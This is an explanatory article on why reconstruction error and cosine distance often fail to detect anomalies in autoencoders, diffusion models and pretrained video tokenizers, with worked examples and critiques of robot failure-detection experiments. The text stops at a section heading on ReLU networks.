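# Why reconstruction error and cosine distance often fail to detect anomalies in generative models

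## How reconstruction is used to detect anomalies

Anomaly detection is the task of identifying inputs that do not belong with the rest, such as a scratched part on a production line, a fraudulent card payment, or a camera frame ruined by glare. Normal data are the inputs that count as ordinary for the task, and an anomaly, or out-of-distribution input, is one that does not come from their distribution. Because anomalies are rare and new ones may not resemble any on record, engineers often build a detector from normal data alone. One popular method is to train a model to reconstruct its input and then flag the inputs it reconstructs poorly.

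Any such detector gives each input an anomaly score, which should be higher for anomalies. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, call a detector perfect if it scores every anomaly higher than every normal input. Detectors in practice fall short of that, so the choice of cutoff and evaluation method matters.

### From a score to a decision

The usual cutoff is a calibration threshold. It sits at a chosen quantile of the scores of held-out normal data, meaning normal inputs that played no part in training. Suppose ten held-out normal images score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and four anomalies score 4.5, 8.5, 11 and 12. With the threshold at the 90% quantile, here 9, the detector flags one of the ten normal images and two of the four anomalies. Lowering the threshold to 8 catches a third anomaly and costs a second false alarm. (A real evaluation would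 count false alarms on fresh normal images, since these ten have already served to set the threshold.)

Because each threshold gives a different trade-off between missed anomalies and false alarms, researchers also evaluate the score without choosing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. The 4 anomalies and 10 normal inputs in the example form 40 pairs, and the anomaly scores higher in 4 + 8 + 10 + 10 = 32 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. Below 0.5, normal inputs tend to score higher than anomalies. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) evaluated detectors this way in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and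 colleagues, 2026) still describes AUROC as the standard metric.

A second common figure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of normal inputs the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. With only four anomalies, the detector has to catch all of them, so the threshold must drop below 4.5. Six of the ten normal images score above it, a rate of 60%. Papers differ in which group they count as the positives, so their figures may not be comparable. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) counts normal inputs as the positives, so its figure is the share of anomalies the detector misses when it passes 95% of normal inputs. On the same fourteen scores, that share is 50%.

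The threshold is set on held-out data because a model may reconstruct its training images much better than new images of the same kind. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) measured this gap for a diffusion-based detector of defects in industrial products. The 99.9th percentile of the detector's pixel-by-pixel anomaly map averaged 8.4 on normal training images, 22.3 on held-out normal images and 24.4 on normal test images. A threshold taken from the training images would therefore flag many normal products as defective.

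The choice of quantile depends on whether a false alarm or a missed anomaly is worse. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) tried 90%, 95% and 100% for a robot that reads gauges. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) set the alarm threshold for one of its detectors at the highest score among held-out normal data, which reduces false alarms but lets more anomalies through.

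### Four ways to produce a reconstruction

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into a code, or latent vector, which is a list of numbers, and the decoder $f$ rebuilds the input from that code. The reconstruction error is usually the mean squared difference over the $n$ pixels:

$$\hat{x} = f(g(x)), \qquad e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

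Training adjusts both networks until the average error over the training set is small. The narrowest layer, the bottleneck, limits how much information the code can carry. In *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, Michelucci (2022) trains an autoencoder on 60,000 handwritten digits, each compressed from 784 pixels to 64 numbers at the bottleneck, and then tests it on 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe. The shoe has the largest error, 0.062. The next largest, 0.022, belongs to a digit that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. Michelucci adds that this kind of detection would be impossible if the network learned the identity mapping, which copies any input.

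In a variational autoencoder the encoder does not output a single code. For each input it outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$ for every number in the code, and during training the decoder works from a random draw, $z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise (mean 0, spread 1, independent in every coordinate). The training loss adds a weighted penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for the distance between this little Gaussian cloud and the standard Gaussian. For one coordinate the penalty is

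$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right),$$

which is zero only at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. A coordinate with mean 2 and spread 1 costs 2. The penalty therefore pulls all codes towards the origin, while the reconstruction error pushes them apart, because a decoder cannot tell inputs apart if they all have the same cloud. The weight on the penalty settles how far each side gets. In *KVAE-3.0* (2026), which presents image and video tokenizers, the decoder reconstructs from a random draw during training. *Token-World* (2026), on robot manipulation, also draws at random in training but takes the mean as the code when it passes codes on to another model. A detector that does the same gets one fixed error per input instead of one that changes from draw to draw.

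A tokenizer is an autoencoder, variational or plain, trained on broad image or video data so that other models can work on its codes instead of on raw pixels. It is frozen if its weights stay fixed while those other models train. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes NVIDIA's video tokenizer, a plain autoencoder without the Gaussian penalty. Its training begins with a loss that combines the pixel difference between input and output with a measure of perceptual similarity. In the configuration that *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) uses, the tokenizer encodes a clip of 33 frames at 256 × 256 pixels as a block of 16 × 9 × 32 × 32 numbers. The resulting code has 147,456 numbers, which is 44 times fewer than the raw colour values but far more than the 64 in the digit example.

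A diffusion model works from noise. During training, a network called the denoiser receives a noisy version of a clean image, $x_t = \alpha_t x + \beta_t \epsilon$, together with the noise level $t$, and learns to estimate the clean image with the smallest mean squared error. To test a new image, the detector adds noise to it, lets the denoiser $D$ estimate what was underneath, and compares the estimate with the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, write the resulting score as an average over noise levels and noise draws:

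$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert D(\alpha_t x + \beta_t \epsilon,\, t) - x \rVert^2$$

Other detectors denoise in several steps, using each estimate to build a slightly less noisy image and then running the denoiser again on that image. Neither version needs a narrow layer, because the noise destroys detail as a bottleneck would, and the network must fill in that detail from what it learned in training.

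### The argument for reconstruction error

In all four cases the case for using the error as an anomaly score has the same form:

1. The model reconstructs normal inputs well.
2. It reconstructs anomalies worse.
3. The difference exceeds the ordinary variation of error among normal inputs.

If all three hold, a threshold on the error separates anomalies from normal inputs.

This reasoning is commonly used. The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) presents it as well suited to railways because labelled examples of faults are scarce. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) trains an autoencoder to detect attacks on cyber-physical systems, using 1,130,950 normal observations and no attacks. Its stated premise is that the autoencoder should reconstruct common patterns accurately and produce larger errors when data depart far from them.

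Training enforces only premise 1, because the loss is an average over normal training inputs and has no term for anything else. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric account of this, in which the objective constrains the model on normal samples but does not limit what else it can reproduce. Even premise 1 is secure only for the training set, as the jump from 8.4 to 22.3 in Zhang's measurements shows.

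Premise 2 relies on a hoped-for side effect of training. The usual argument is that a model with limited capacity uses it all on the patterns in its training data, leaving none for other patterns. Michelucci's shoe example is consistent with this explanation. But a model may learn something more general than its training data, which lets it reconstruct inputs it wasn't trained on. Bouman and Heskes define the worst case as an anomaly far from all the training data whose error is no higher than the lowest error on any training input. Anomalies can escape detection in several ways, including identity mapping, out-of-bounds reconstruction and leakage through a diffusion model.

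Premise 3 can fail even when premise 2 holds on average. In the numerical example, the anomalies average a score of 9 and the normal images 5.5, yet the 90% threshold misses half the anomalies because the normal images' scores vary so much. The shoe is easier to separate from the digits, because its error is nearly three times the highest digit error.

How often the premises hold depends heavily on the pair of datasets. Javid and colleagues compared detectors on twelve pairings of four image collections, with one collection as normal data and another as anomalies. DDPM-OOD, an established detector that uses a diffusion model's reconstruction errors, reached an AUROC of 0.996 with house numbers as normal data and celebrity faces as anomalies. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of a hundred kinds of object, as normal data, it scored 0.496 on the faces and 0.462 on CIFAR-10, a similar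 set with ten other kinds. These results are no better than chance, and in the CIFAR-10 pairing the anomalies got the lower score slightly more often than not. The detector's average AUROC over all twelve pairings, 0.817, hides this variation.

### Normal-only models and general-purpose tokenizers

The argument so far for premise 2 assumes that the model learned only from the task's normal data. This is true of the digit autoencoder and of the diffusion models in the comparison by Javid and colleagues, who list the need for such a model as a limitation of their method. Discussions of reconstruction error often fail to distinguish these models from general-purpose tokenizers, for which the assumption is false.

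The Cosmos tokenizer was trained on video drawn from about 20 million hours of raw footage, including driving, hand movements, human activity and nature. The categories were not limited, because the tokenizer was meant to reconstruct whatever video a user might give it. If an engineer uses the frozen tokenizer on an inspection robot's video, a clear view of a gauge and a view spoiled by glare are both the kind of input it was trained to reconstruct. Glare is still an anomaly for the inspection task, even if the training video contained many frames with glare. Limited capacity is therefore no reason to expect the tokenizer to reconstruct the glare view worse. When the anomaly score is plain reconstruction error, the robot's normal data are used only to calibrate the threshold.

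For a model this broad, it is rarely clear whether the tokenizer has seen inputs like this one, so trying to check rarely helps defend premise 2. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes defining "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage of training, and notes that outsiders often cannot observe the pretraining data, especially for proprietary language and video models. *OODBench* (2026) similarly argues that the line between inside and outside the distribution becomes ill-defined for vision-language models trained on open-world data.

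NVIDIA filtered out the 15% of clips with the worst visual quality, for faults such as blur and overexposure, along with animation and video-game footage. Blurred or overexposed frames are therefore probably rarer in the tokenizer's training data than in the world. This is a weak reason to expect somewhat larger reconstruction errors on them, since other factors also affect the size of the error.

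Premise 2 depends on the data a model was trained on, not on whether its weights are frozen. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026), for example, trains a separate tokenizer from scratch on each of three domains and then freezes it. Such a tokenizer is much closer to the digit autoencoder than to Cosmos.

### The parallel argument for cosine distance

The other common score ignores the decoder and looks at the code. The detector averages the codes $z_1, \dots, z_N$ of normal inputs into a mean code $m$ and measures how far the code $z$ of a new input turns away from it:

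$$d(z) = 1 - \frac{z \cdot m}{\lVert z \rVert\,\lVert m \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. The length of the code plays no part. The argument for this score runs parallel to the one for reconstruction error:

1. The codes of normal inputs share a direction, so their average points along it.
2. The codes of anomalies point elsewhere.
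3. The difference exceeds the ordinary spread of directions among normal codes.

Again, a threshold then separates the two groups.

The argument for cosine distance is weaker, because training for reconstruction enforces none of its premises. The reconstruction loss compares the output with the input, and a decoder can work just as well from codes that point in all directions as from codes in a narrow cone. Cosmos's developers state that they add no other loss on the codes. A variational autoencoder does have one, but it pulls codes towards the origin without favouring any direction. If the normal codes do point in all directions, they nearly cancel when averaged, and the direction of the average depends largely on which examples happen to be in the sample. Robotics researchers have tested both scores with the Cosmos tokenizer. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator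 Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a two-armed robot. Ho and colleagues used the gauge-reading robot, and cosine distance was one of the two worst scores there. They attributed this to the codes, which had no consistent dominant direction for an average to capture.

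## Two robot experiments in which these scores did badly

Ho and colleagues built their detector for Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot that reads gauges in an office and an industrial site while a human steers its camera. They sorted videos of its inspections, each about ten seconds long, into successes, known failures and anomalies. In a success, the camera centres on the gauge and the reading is accurate. In a known failure, the reading is inaccurate because something blocks the gauge, or the camera misses it or views it at too wide an angle. In an anomaly, glare, shadow or blur prevents any reading.

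The detector contains two models that work on codes from the frozen Cosmos tokenizer. Each model predicts the code of the next frame, which the decoder turns into an image. One model learned from 14 videos of successes and the other from 14 videos of known failures, with no anomalies in either set.

The team compared seven anomaly scores. Reconstruction error compares images pixel by pixel. Latent prediction error is the difference between the code the model predicted for the next frame and that frame's actual code. Three scores measure how far a code is from the average code of the calibration videos. Cosine distance depends only on direction, Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, and Mahalanobis distance measures distance in units of the calibration codes' spread in each direction. The other two scores are how much the codes vary over time and the loss the model was trained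 to minimize. Each video gets the highest score of any pair of frames in it, so a single pair can push the video over the threshold.

### An anomaly needs two rejections

The team set each model's threshold at the 90%, 95% or 100% quantile of its calibration scores, using 45 further successes for the success model and 37 further known failures for the failure model. A model rejects a video that scores above its threshold, and the two results together determine the label.

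| Success model | Failure model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | rejects | success |
| rejects | accepts | known failure |
| rejects | rejects | anomaly |
| accepts | accepts | none |

With this rule, the detector cannot identify more anomalies than one that uses the success model alone. The failure model must also reject a success before the detector can label it a success. A score that doesn't separate any of the three groups therefore does badly on all of them.

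The test set had 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 anomalies. The table shows the percentage of each group labeled correctly, with thresholds at the 90% and 95% quantiles.

| Score | Anomalies, 90% | Anomalies, 95% | Known failures, 90% | Known failures, 95% | Successes, 90% | Successes, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Latent prediction error | 91 | 77 | 92 | 89 | 91 | 76 |
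| Training loss | 85 | 55 | 89 | 76 | 80 | 51 |
| Euclidean distance | 55 | 38 | 81 | 73 | 40 | 18 |
| Variation over time | 53 | 30 | 59 | 43 | 33 | 7 |
| Reconstruction error | 49 | 36 | 49 | 19 | 40 | 38 |
| Cosine distance | 40 | 36 | 68 | 51 | 42 | 29 |

Ho and colleagues write that raising the quantile trades accuracy on anomalies for accuracy on nominal videos. In their tables, however, raising it from 90% to 95% lowered the rates for all three groups under every score except Mahalanobis distance. This happens under the two-rejection rule because a higher threshold makes the failure model accept more successes, which then get no label. At the 100% quantile, where the threshold is the highest calibration score, latent prediction error identified none of the anomalies and only 4 of the 45 successes.

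Some of these differences are small for a test set of 53 anomalies. At the 90% quantile, cosine distance identified 21 anomalies, reconstruction error 26 and Euclidean distance 29. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 36% to 62% for reconstruction error and 41% to 67% for Euclidean distance. Latent prediction error identified clearly more, 48 of 53 (80% to 96%). These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the videos as independent and the team collected them all within a month at two sites. Training the models three times changed the results by at most one video, but that does not address the uncertainty from the small test set.

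The success model alone gives a better comparison, since most detectors of this kind learn from normal data only. At the 90% quantile, it rejected 24 of the 53 anomalies using cosine distance, 28 using reconstruction error, 34 using variation over time, 40 using Euclidean distance and 50 using latent prediction error. Cosine distance and reconstruction error are still the two worst, and each now catches at least 12 fewer anomalous videos than Euclidean distance.

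These rates are still better than chance. If a score had nothing to do with glare or blur, about 10% of the anomalies would land above a threshold set at the 90% quantile of successes. Reconstruction error put 53% of them there and cosine distance 45%. Both scores therefore seem to carry some signal, though too little to be useful. (The tables omit the share of test successes that the success model rejected, so it is hard to know whether the false-alarm rate really was near 10%.)

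The team also compared when each alarm came with when a human observer recognized the problem. At the 95% quantile, the success model's alarms for anomalies came before the human by an average of 3.5 seconds with cosine distance, 2.1 seconds with reconstruction error and 1.8 seconds with latent prediction error. How early the alarms come is a poor guide to a score's quality, since cosine distance raised them earlier than latent prediction error but caught fewer than half as many anomalies.

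### The explanations for the two worst scores

Ho and colleagues attribute the weakness of reconstruction error to the tokenizer. They think that because NVIDIA trained it for reconstruction, it left little anomaly signal even for a video of a failure. Published figures make this plausible. The codes in the gauge experiment have one sixteenth of the frame's height and width, which matches the continuous video tokenizer with the strongest compression in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*. On NVIDIA's test collection of driving, robot, first-person and web videos, that tokenizer has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 2.6% of the full brightness range.

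The team did not separately test this explanation or the one for cosine distance, which is that the codes lack a dominant direction. To test the tokenizer's role, they could have trained an autoencoder on gauge successes alone and compared its errors on the same videos. The closest test in the paper is a rerun on more heavily compressed video, which changed the share of anomalies identified by reconstruction error by only a few points. To test the explanation for cosine distance, one could scale each code to length one and measure the length of their average, which the paper does not report. A value near 0 would confirm that the codes share no direction.

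It is also not entirely clear what "reconstruction error" measured. The paper defines it as the pixel-level error between input and reconstruction, which sounds like the error in the tokenizer's copy of a frame. But both predictive models use the same tokenizer, so if the tokenizer alone made the copy, each video would have a single score compared against two thresholds. Suppose the success threshold were 5 and the failure threshold 8. A video scoring 6 would count as a known failure, a video scoring 9 as an anomaly, and no video could count as a success. If the thresholds were reversed, no video could count as a known failure. Yet at the 90% quantile this score identified 40% of successes and 49% of known failures.

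If the tables follow the stated rule, the score must depend on the predictive models, and the image being compared was probably the decoded prediction of the next frame. The gauge experiment would then be an imperfect test of whether the tokenizer copies anomalies well, because the error combines the tokenizer's mistakes with the predictor's. Reconstruction error and latent prediction error would also measure the same prediction, one in pixels and the other in codes, even though they differed greatly in how well they detected anomalies.

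### Discrepancies in the gauge tables

The splits listed in the paper are 28 training, 12 validation, 82 calibration and 135 test videos. These add up to 257, but the stated total is 290.

The near-perfect Mahalanobis results need more caution than the others. No whole number of videos out of 45 or 37 gives exactly 90% or 95%. Both percentages would fit a set of 20, which is the number of training and validation videos in each group. The rates for successes and known failures also match the quantile exactly, at 90%, 95% and 100%. This is the expected pattern if the team scored the same videos it used to set the threshold, though it might have another cause. Ho and colleagues also warn that this score was prone to overfitting to the calibration set.

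Three of the rates listed at the 100% quantile seem to have been calculated from the size of a different group. For example, the rate for reconstruction error on known failures is listed as 16.98%, which is 9 out of 53, but there were 37 known failures, and no count out of 37 gives that rate. These look like copying errors, and they do not affect the comparison at the 90% and 95% quantiles.

Contrary to the text, the success model did not catch every anomaly that the failure model caught. For cosine distance at the 90% quantile, the failure model rejected 23 anomalies and both models rejected 21, so the success model missed two of those 23. For reconstruction error at the 95% quantile, it missed five that the failure model rejected.

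The reconstruction and cosine results at 90% and 95% all correspond to whole numbers of videos in the right groups, so the check gives no reason to doubt that these scores did badly. But the finding still comes from one small dataset. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, ran the released code on three larger simulated benchmarks of robot tasks, with 319 to 500 runs in each. They used only the success model and kept whichever of the seven scores did best on each benchmark. The AUROC was 0.88 on the benchmark with the shortest runs, 0.80 on the next and 0.61 on the one with the longest, where successful runs averaged 8,557 simulation steps. Keeping the best of seven scores inflates the AUROC, so 0.61 is a weak result. Zhang and colleagues do not name the winning scores, so their results can't be used to confirm or overturn the ranking from the gauge videos.

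### Cable handling with a two-armed robot

The robot in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* plugs cables into equipment in a data centre while a technician controls it from more than 7,000 miles away. The usual failure is a dropped cable. Ward and colleagues used 83 normal runs for training and validation, and held out 14 normal runs and 9 failures.

Their own detector resembles the gauge detector, with a predictive model that works on Cosmos codes. The model also takes in a sequence of past images, the robot's joint readings and its commands. For each number in the next code, it predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The anomaly score, called world-model uncertainty, is the average of these standard deviations, which should be larger in situations unlike those the model trained on.

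The reconstruction-error baseline used a separate autoencoder trained entirely on normal data, rather than the Cosmos tokenizer. The usual argument for reconstruction error depends on this setup. Cosine distance was not tested. The closest baseline was the mean squared difference between a run's code in that autoencoder and the nearest code from normal data.

They split the 14 held-out normal runs in half at random, set the threshold at the 85% quantile of the scores in one half, and tested on the other half and the 9 failures. They repeated this 32 times and averaged the results.

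| Score | Normal runs passed (%) | Failures caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 87.9 | 95.1 |
| Density of normal codes | 86.8 | 91.3 |
| World-model prediction error | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| Distance to nearest normal code | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| Reconstruction error | 80.6 | 45.8 |
| Random scores | 55.3 | 25.7 |

Reconstruction error missed more than half of the failures. Its accuracy over all 16 test runs was 61.0%. A detector that flagged every run would have scored 56%, because most of the runs were failures.

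The sample has only 9 failures, so each one accounts for 11 percentage points, and 45.8% corresponds to about 4 of them. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 9 is 19% to 73%. Repeating the split 32 times does little to reduce this uncertainty, because each split redraws the normal runs but reuses the same 9 failures. The thresholds were also unstable. A threshold at the 85% quantile should flag about 15% of normal runs, but with random scores it flagged 45%.

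The same caution applies to the 95.1% figure. Ward and colleagues also tested the uncertainty score in a much larger simulation, where a program pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. Across 2,048 runs with a recoloured block or altered friction, uncertainty was generally higher than in normal runs. They report no reconstruction errors for that simulation.

The uncertainty score did far worse in a later test on surgical robots. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried an adapted version on 320 failed runs. It caught 5 (1.6%) from a fixed camera and 13 (4.1%) from a camera on the robot's wrist. A strict threshold only partly explains this, because the rates rose only to 7.8% and 6.9% when Huang and colleagues chose thresholds in hindsight to allow 5% false alarms on each task. They used a different image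 encoder and measured uncertainty as the spread of 16 sampled predictions, so this was not an exact replication. Still, the results suggest that the success of world-model uncertainty on the cable task may not carry over to other robots.

### Broad pretraining cannot be the whole explanation

Ward and colleagues trained an autoencoder on normal data only, and its reconstruction error still missed most failures. Restricting the training data is therefore not a sure remedy for the problem in the gauge result, where the tokenizer may have learned to copy almost any video. Broad pretraining may well make the problem worse, but a model can fail in this way without it.

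One possible reason is that once a dropped cable is out of view, the gripper looks much as it did before picking the cable up, which is common in the normal data. An autoencoder that processes one moment at a time could reconstruct that scene well and have no way to detect the drop. Ward and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute the advantage of their own scores to historical context.

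But history can't explain the whole gap either. The density score in the table, which measures how improbable a single code is under a model of normal codes, caught 91.3% of failures. In this small sample, individual codes contained evidence of most failures, but reconstruction error did not detect it.

In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) tested several baselines, including the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on normal data, on six tasks such as setting a table and sorting waste. Many of the failures involve familiar objects in the wrong place or the wrong order. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for no association with the truth. Even with the best possible threshold, no baseline averaged more than 0.32 on one dataset or 0.34 on the other. Their own method, which tracks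 object positions and compares them with expert demonstrations, reached 0.75 and 0.72. Since every baseline did poorly, this is weaker evidence against reconstruction error in particular than the cable experiment, where other learned scores did well on the same runs.

The gauge and cable experiments involved different robots, failures, thresholds and networks, so comparing them can't show how much of the problem comes from pretraining. A direct comparison would run the Cosmos tokenizer and an autoencoder trained only on gauge successes over the same 53 anomalous videos, and score plain reconstructions from both.

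## How autoencoders copy inputs they were never trained on

An autoencoder trained only on normal data, like the one in the cable experiment, may still copy inputs unlike anything in its training set, because training never penalises it for copying an anomaly well.

In the extreme case, an autoencoder learns the identity mapping, where $f(g(x)) = x$ for every possible input $x$ and every error is zero. In out-of-bounds reconstruction, the network copies only some of the inputs that lie far from all its training data. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained an autoencoder on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It reproduced blank images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits, but failed to reproduce a shirt. Someone who tested it only on pictures of clothing would have found nearly perfect detection and missed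 these failures.

A narrow bottleneck prevents an autoencoder from learning an identity mapping, but it does not prevent out-of-bounds reconstruction. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from treating the two as the same.

### The "identical shortcut" and the reply to it

*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) reports a case where longer training made detection worse. The researchers trained a single model on normal examples from all 15 categories of MVTec-AD, a collection of product photographs. A pretrained image network turned each photograph into a grid of feature vectors, which the model had to reconstruct. The researchers tried three common architectures and measured the AUROC every ten passes through the training data. The training loss kept falling, but the AUROC dropped severely after an early peak. When they rendered the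 reconstructed features as pictures, the defects were still there. They call this copying the "identical shortcut".

They give the algebra for a single layer with as many outputs as inputs. Such a layer turns a feature vector $x$ of length $C$ into

$$y = xW + b,$$

where $W$ is a $C \times C$ matrix. Training pulls $y$ towards $x$ on normal data, and the weights can achieve this by drifting to $W = I$ (the matrix that changes nothing) and $b = 0$. The layer then copies any vector at all.

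Zero error requires $W = I$ only if the normal vectors vary in all $C$ directions. If they vary in fewer, $W$ has to copy those directions, but the training data don't constrain its effect on the others. Fifteen categories together probably vary in more directions than a single category does. This would be consistent with another of their results, that the AUROC of the simplest architecture kept rising as its loss fell when they trained a separate model for each category.

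Their model makes copying harder by adding noise to the training inputs and preventing the network from using a vector or its immediate neighbours to reconstruct that vector. It reached an AUROC of 0.965 on the 15 categories, compared with 0.881 for the next best method.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, call the shortcut account erroneous because it overlooks the width of the code. Their Proposition 1 concerns the layers on either side of the bottleneck. Suppose the layer before the code has $D$ numbers, the code has $d$, and the layer after it has $D$ again. If $d < D/2$, the autoencoder cannot learn the identity mapping. The proof has four steps:

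1. A decoder cannot restore information that the code has lost, so an identity mapping needs a bottleneck that preserves everything.
2. With linear maps $W_1$ into the code and $W_2$ out of it, this requires $W_1 W_2 = I$.
3. That is $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknown weights.
4. A solution needs at least as many unknowns as equations, which means $d \ge D/2$.

The conclusion is true, but the threshold should be $d = D$, not $d = D/2$. For $D = 4$ and $d = 3$, step 4 allows an identity mapping because there are 24 unknowns for 16 equations. But the identity is impossible, because every output of $W_1 W_2$ is a combination of the three rows of $W_2$, and three vectors cannot span a four-dimensional space. The same argument excludes the identity for every $d$ below $D$. Nonlinear layers have a similar limit. By a theorem of Brouwer's, a continuous encoder that maps a full $n$-dimensional region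 to fewer than $n$ numbers must give some pair of inputs the same code.

More seriously, a detector can fail without a full identity mapping. A linear bottleneck of width $d$ can copy every vector in a $d$-dimensional subspace exactly. Suppose $D$ is 1,024, $d$ is 100, and the normal vectors vary in only 20 directions. Proposition 1 rules out the identity mapping, but the bottleneck can still preserve 80 more directions in which normal data never vary. If the trained weights happen to preserve them, the autoencoder exactly reconstructs an anomaly that differs from normal data only in those directions.

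Cai and colleagues observed that autoencoders below their threshold of $D/2$ still reconstruct some abnormal regions. They attribute this to the network's ability to generalize and argue for limiting the information in the code. Their measurements do not test the threshold. On chest X-rays, where $D/2$ was 512, errors fell as the code widened to 512 and then stopped falling. Even beyond 512, abnormal images had larger errors than normal ones, so no identity mapping appeared on either side of the threshold.

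Both papers can be right about their own case, because the algebra of You and colleagues needs a layer of constant width, and a narrow code blocks that particular solution. But the drop in AUROC that You and colleagues observed may not have come from an identity mapping, because a similar drop can occur without one. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) reports an example from a particle detector at CERN. Its autoencoder compressed eight measurements of each jet, a spray of particles from a collision, into six numbers. The normal data were simulated jets from events with top quarks, and the anomalies were jets containing hypothetical dark-matter particles. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 as the error on normal jets approached its minimum. Bottlenecks of five, four, three and two numbers gave the same poor result. The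 detector therefore failed even with the three narrowest codes, which satisfy Cai and colleagues' condition because the neighbouring layers had ten nodes.

People who build detectors still worry about the shortcut. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* that they eliminate it by training a model to predict the next state of a cloud application instead of copying the current one. This removes the direct route from input to output, but where a system changes slowly, repeating the last state is still a good prediction, and a fault that persists would become predictable too. Their method beat the best competitor by 0.9% to 3.1% in F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on three datasets. Those comparisons are between whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of prediction.

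### Zero error at any distance

Bouman and Heskes explain how a network with a narrow bottleneck can copy inputs far outside its training data. They begin with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the flat surface closest to the data and replaces each point with the nearest point on that surface. We call this surface a plane, though it may have any number of dimensions $d$ below $n$.

Shift the data so that their average is at the origin, and let $V$ be a matrix whose $d$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one that span the plane. The code of $x$ is $V^\top x$ and its reconstruction is $VV^\top x$. Now take any point on the plane, $a = Vc$, where $c$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Because the columns are perpendicular and have length one, $V^\top V = I$, and so

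$$VV^\top a = V(V^\top V)c = Vc = a.$$

The reconstruction equals the input, and the error is exactly zero. Nothing in this limits the size of $c$.

It remains to show that $a$ can be far from every training point. Let $p_i = VV^\top x_i$ be the point on the plane nearest to the training point $x_i$. The line from $x_i$ to $p_i$ is perpendicular to the plane, so Pythagoras gives

$$\lVert a - x_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x_i - p_i \rVert^2 + \lVert a - p_i \rVert^2.$$

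The second term grows without limit as $a$ moves along the plane. If $a$ starts at the outer edge of the points $p_i$ and moves outwards, it gets farther from all the training points at once. So there are inputs with zero reconstruction error arbitrarily far from all the training data.

A linear autoencoder behaves in the same way. It has no activation functions, so however many layers it has, they collapse into one matrix for the encoder and one for the decoder. At the best solution the encoder is $CV^\top$ and the decoder is $VC^{-1}$, where $C$ can be any invertible $d \times d$ matrix. Together they give

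$$VC^{-1}CV^\top = VV^\top,$$

which is the PCA reconstruction again. If the layers also have bias terms, the best biases subtract the average of the data before encoding and add it back after decoding. The plane then runs through the average instead of the origin, and the rest of the argument stands.

For example, suppose every normal point in a two-dimensional dataset lies on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (2, 2), and a linear autoencoder compresses each point to one number. The best reconstruction replaces both coordinates with their average. The table also includes a version with one ReLU unit, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

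| Input | Distance to nearest normal point | Error, linear | Error, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.6, 1.4) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (100, 100) | 139 | 0 | 0 |
| (−100, −100) | 143 | 0 | 10,000 |

The network reconstructs the point (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), so the error is positive. The point (100, 100) is 139 times as far from the normal data, yet the network reconstructs it exactly. Its error is therefore lower than that of (1.6, 1.4), which could easily be a normal point with slight measurement noise. This happens because the error measures only how far an input is from the learned line, not where it lies along the line. The same problem occurs with three coordinates, when normal points are multiples of (1, 1, 1) and the code is still one number. The code is then narrower than half the layer, as Proposition 1 requires, but the network still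 reconstructs (100, 100, 100) exactly.

### Why ReLU networks behave like planes beyond the data

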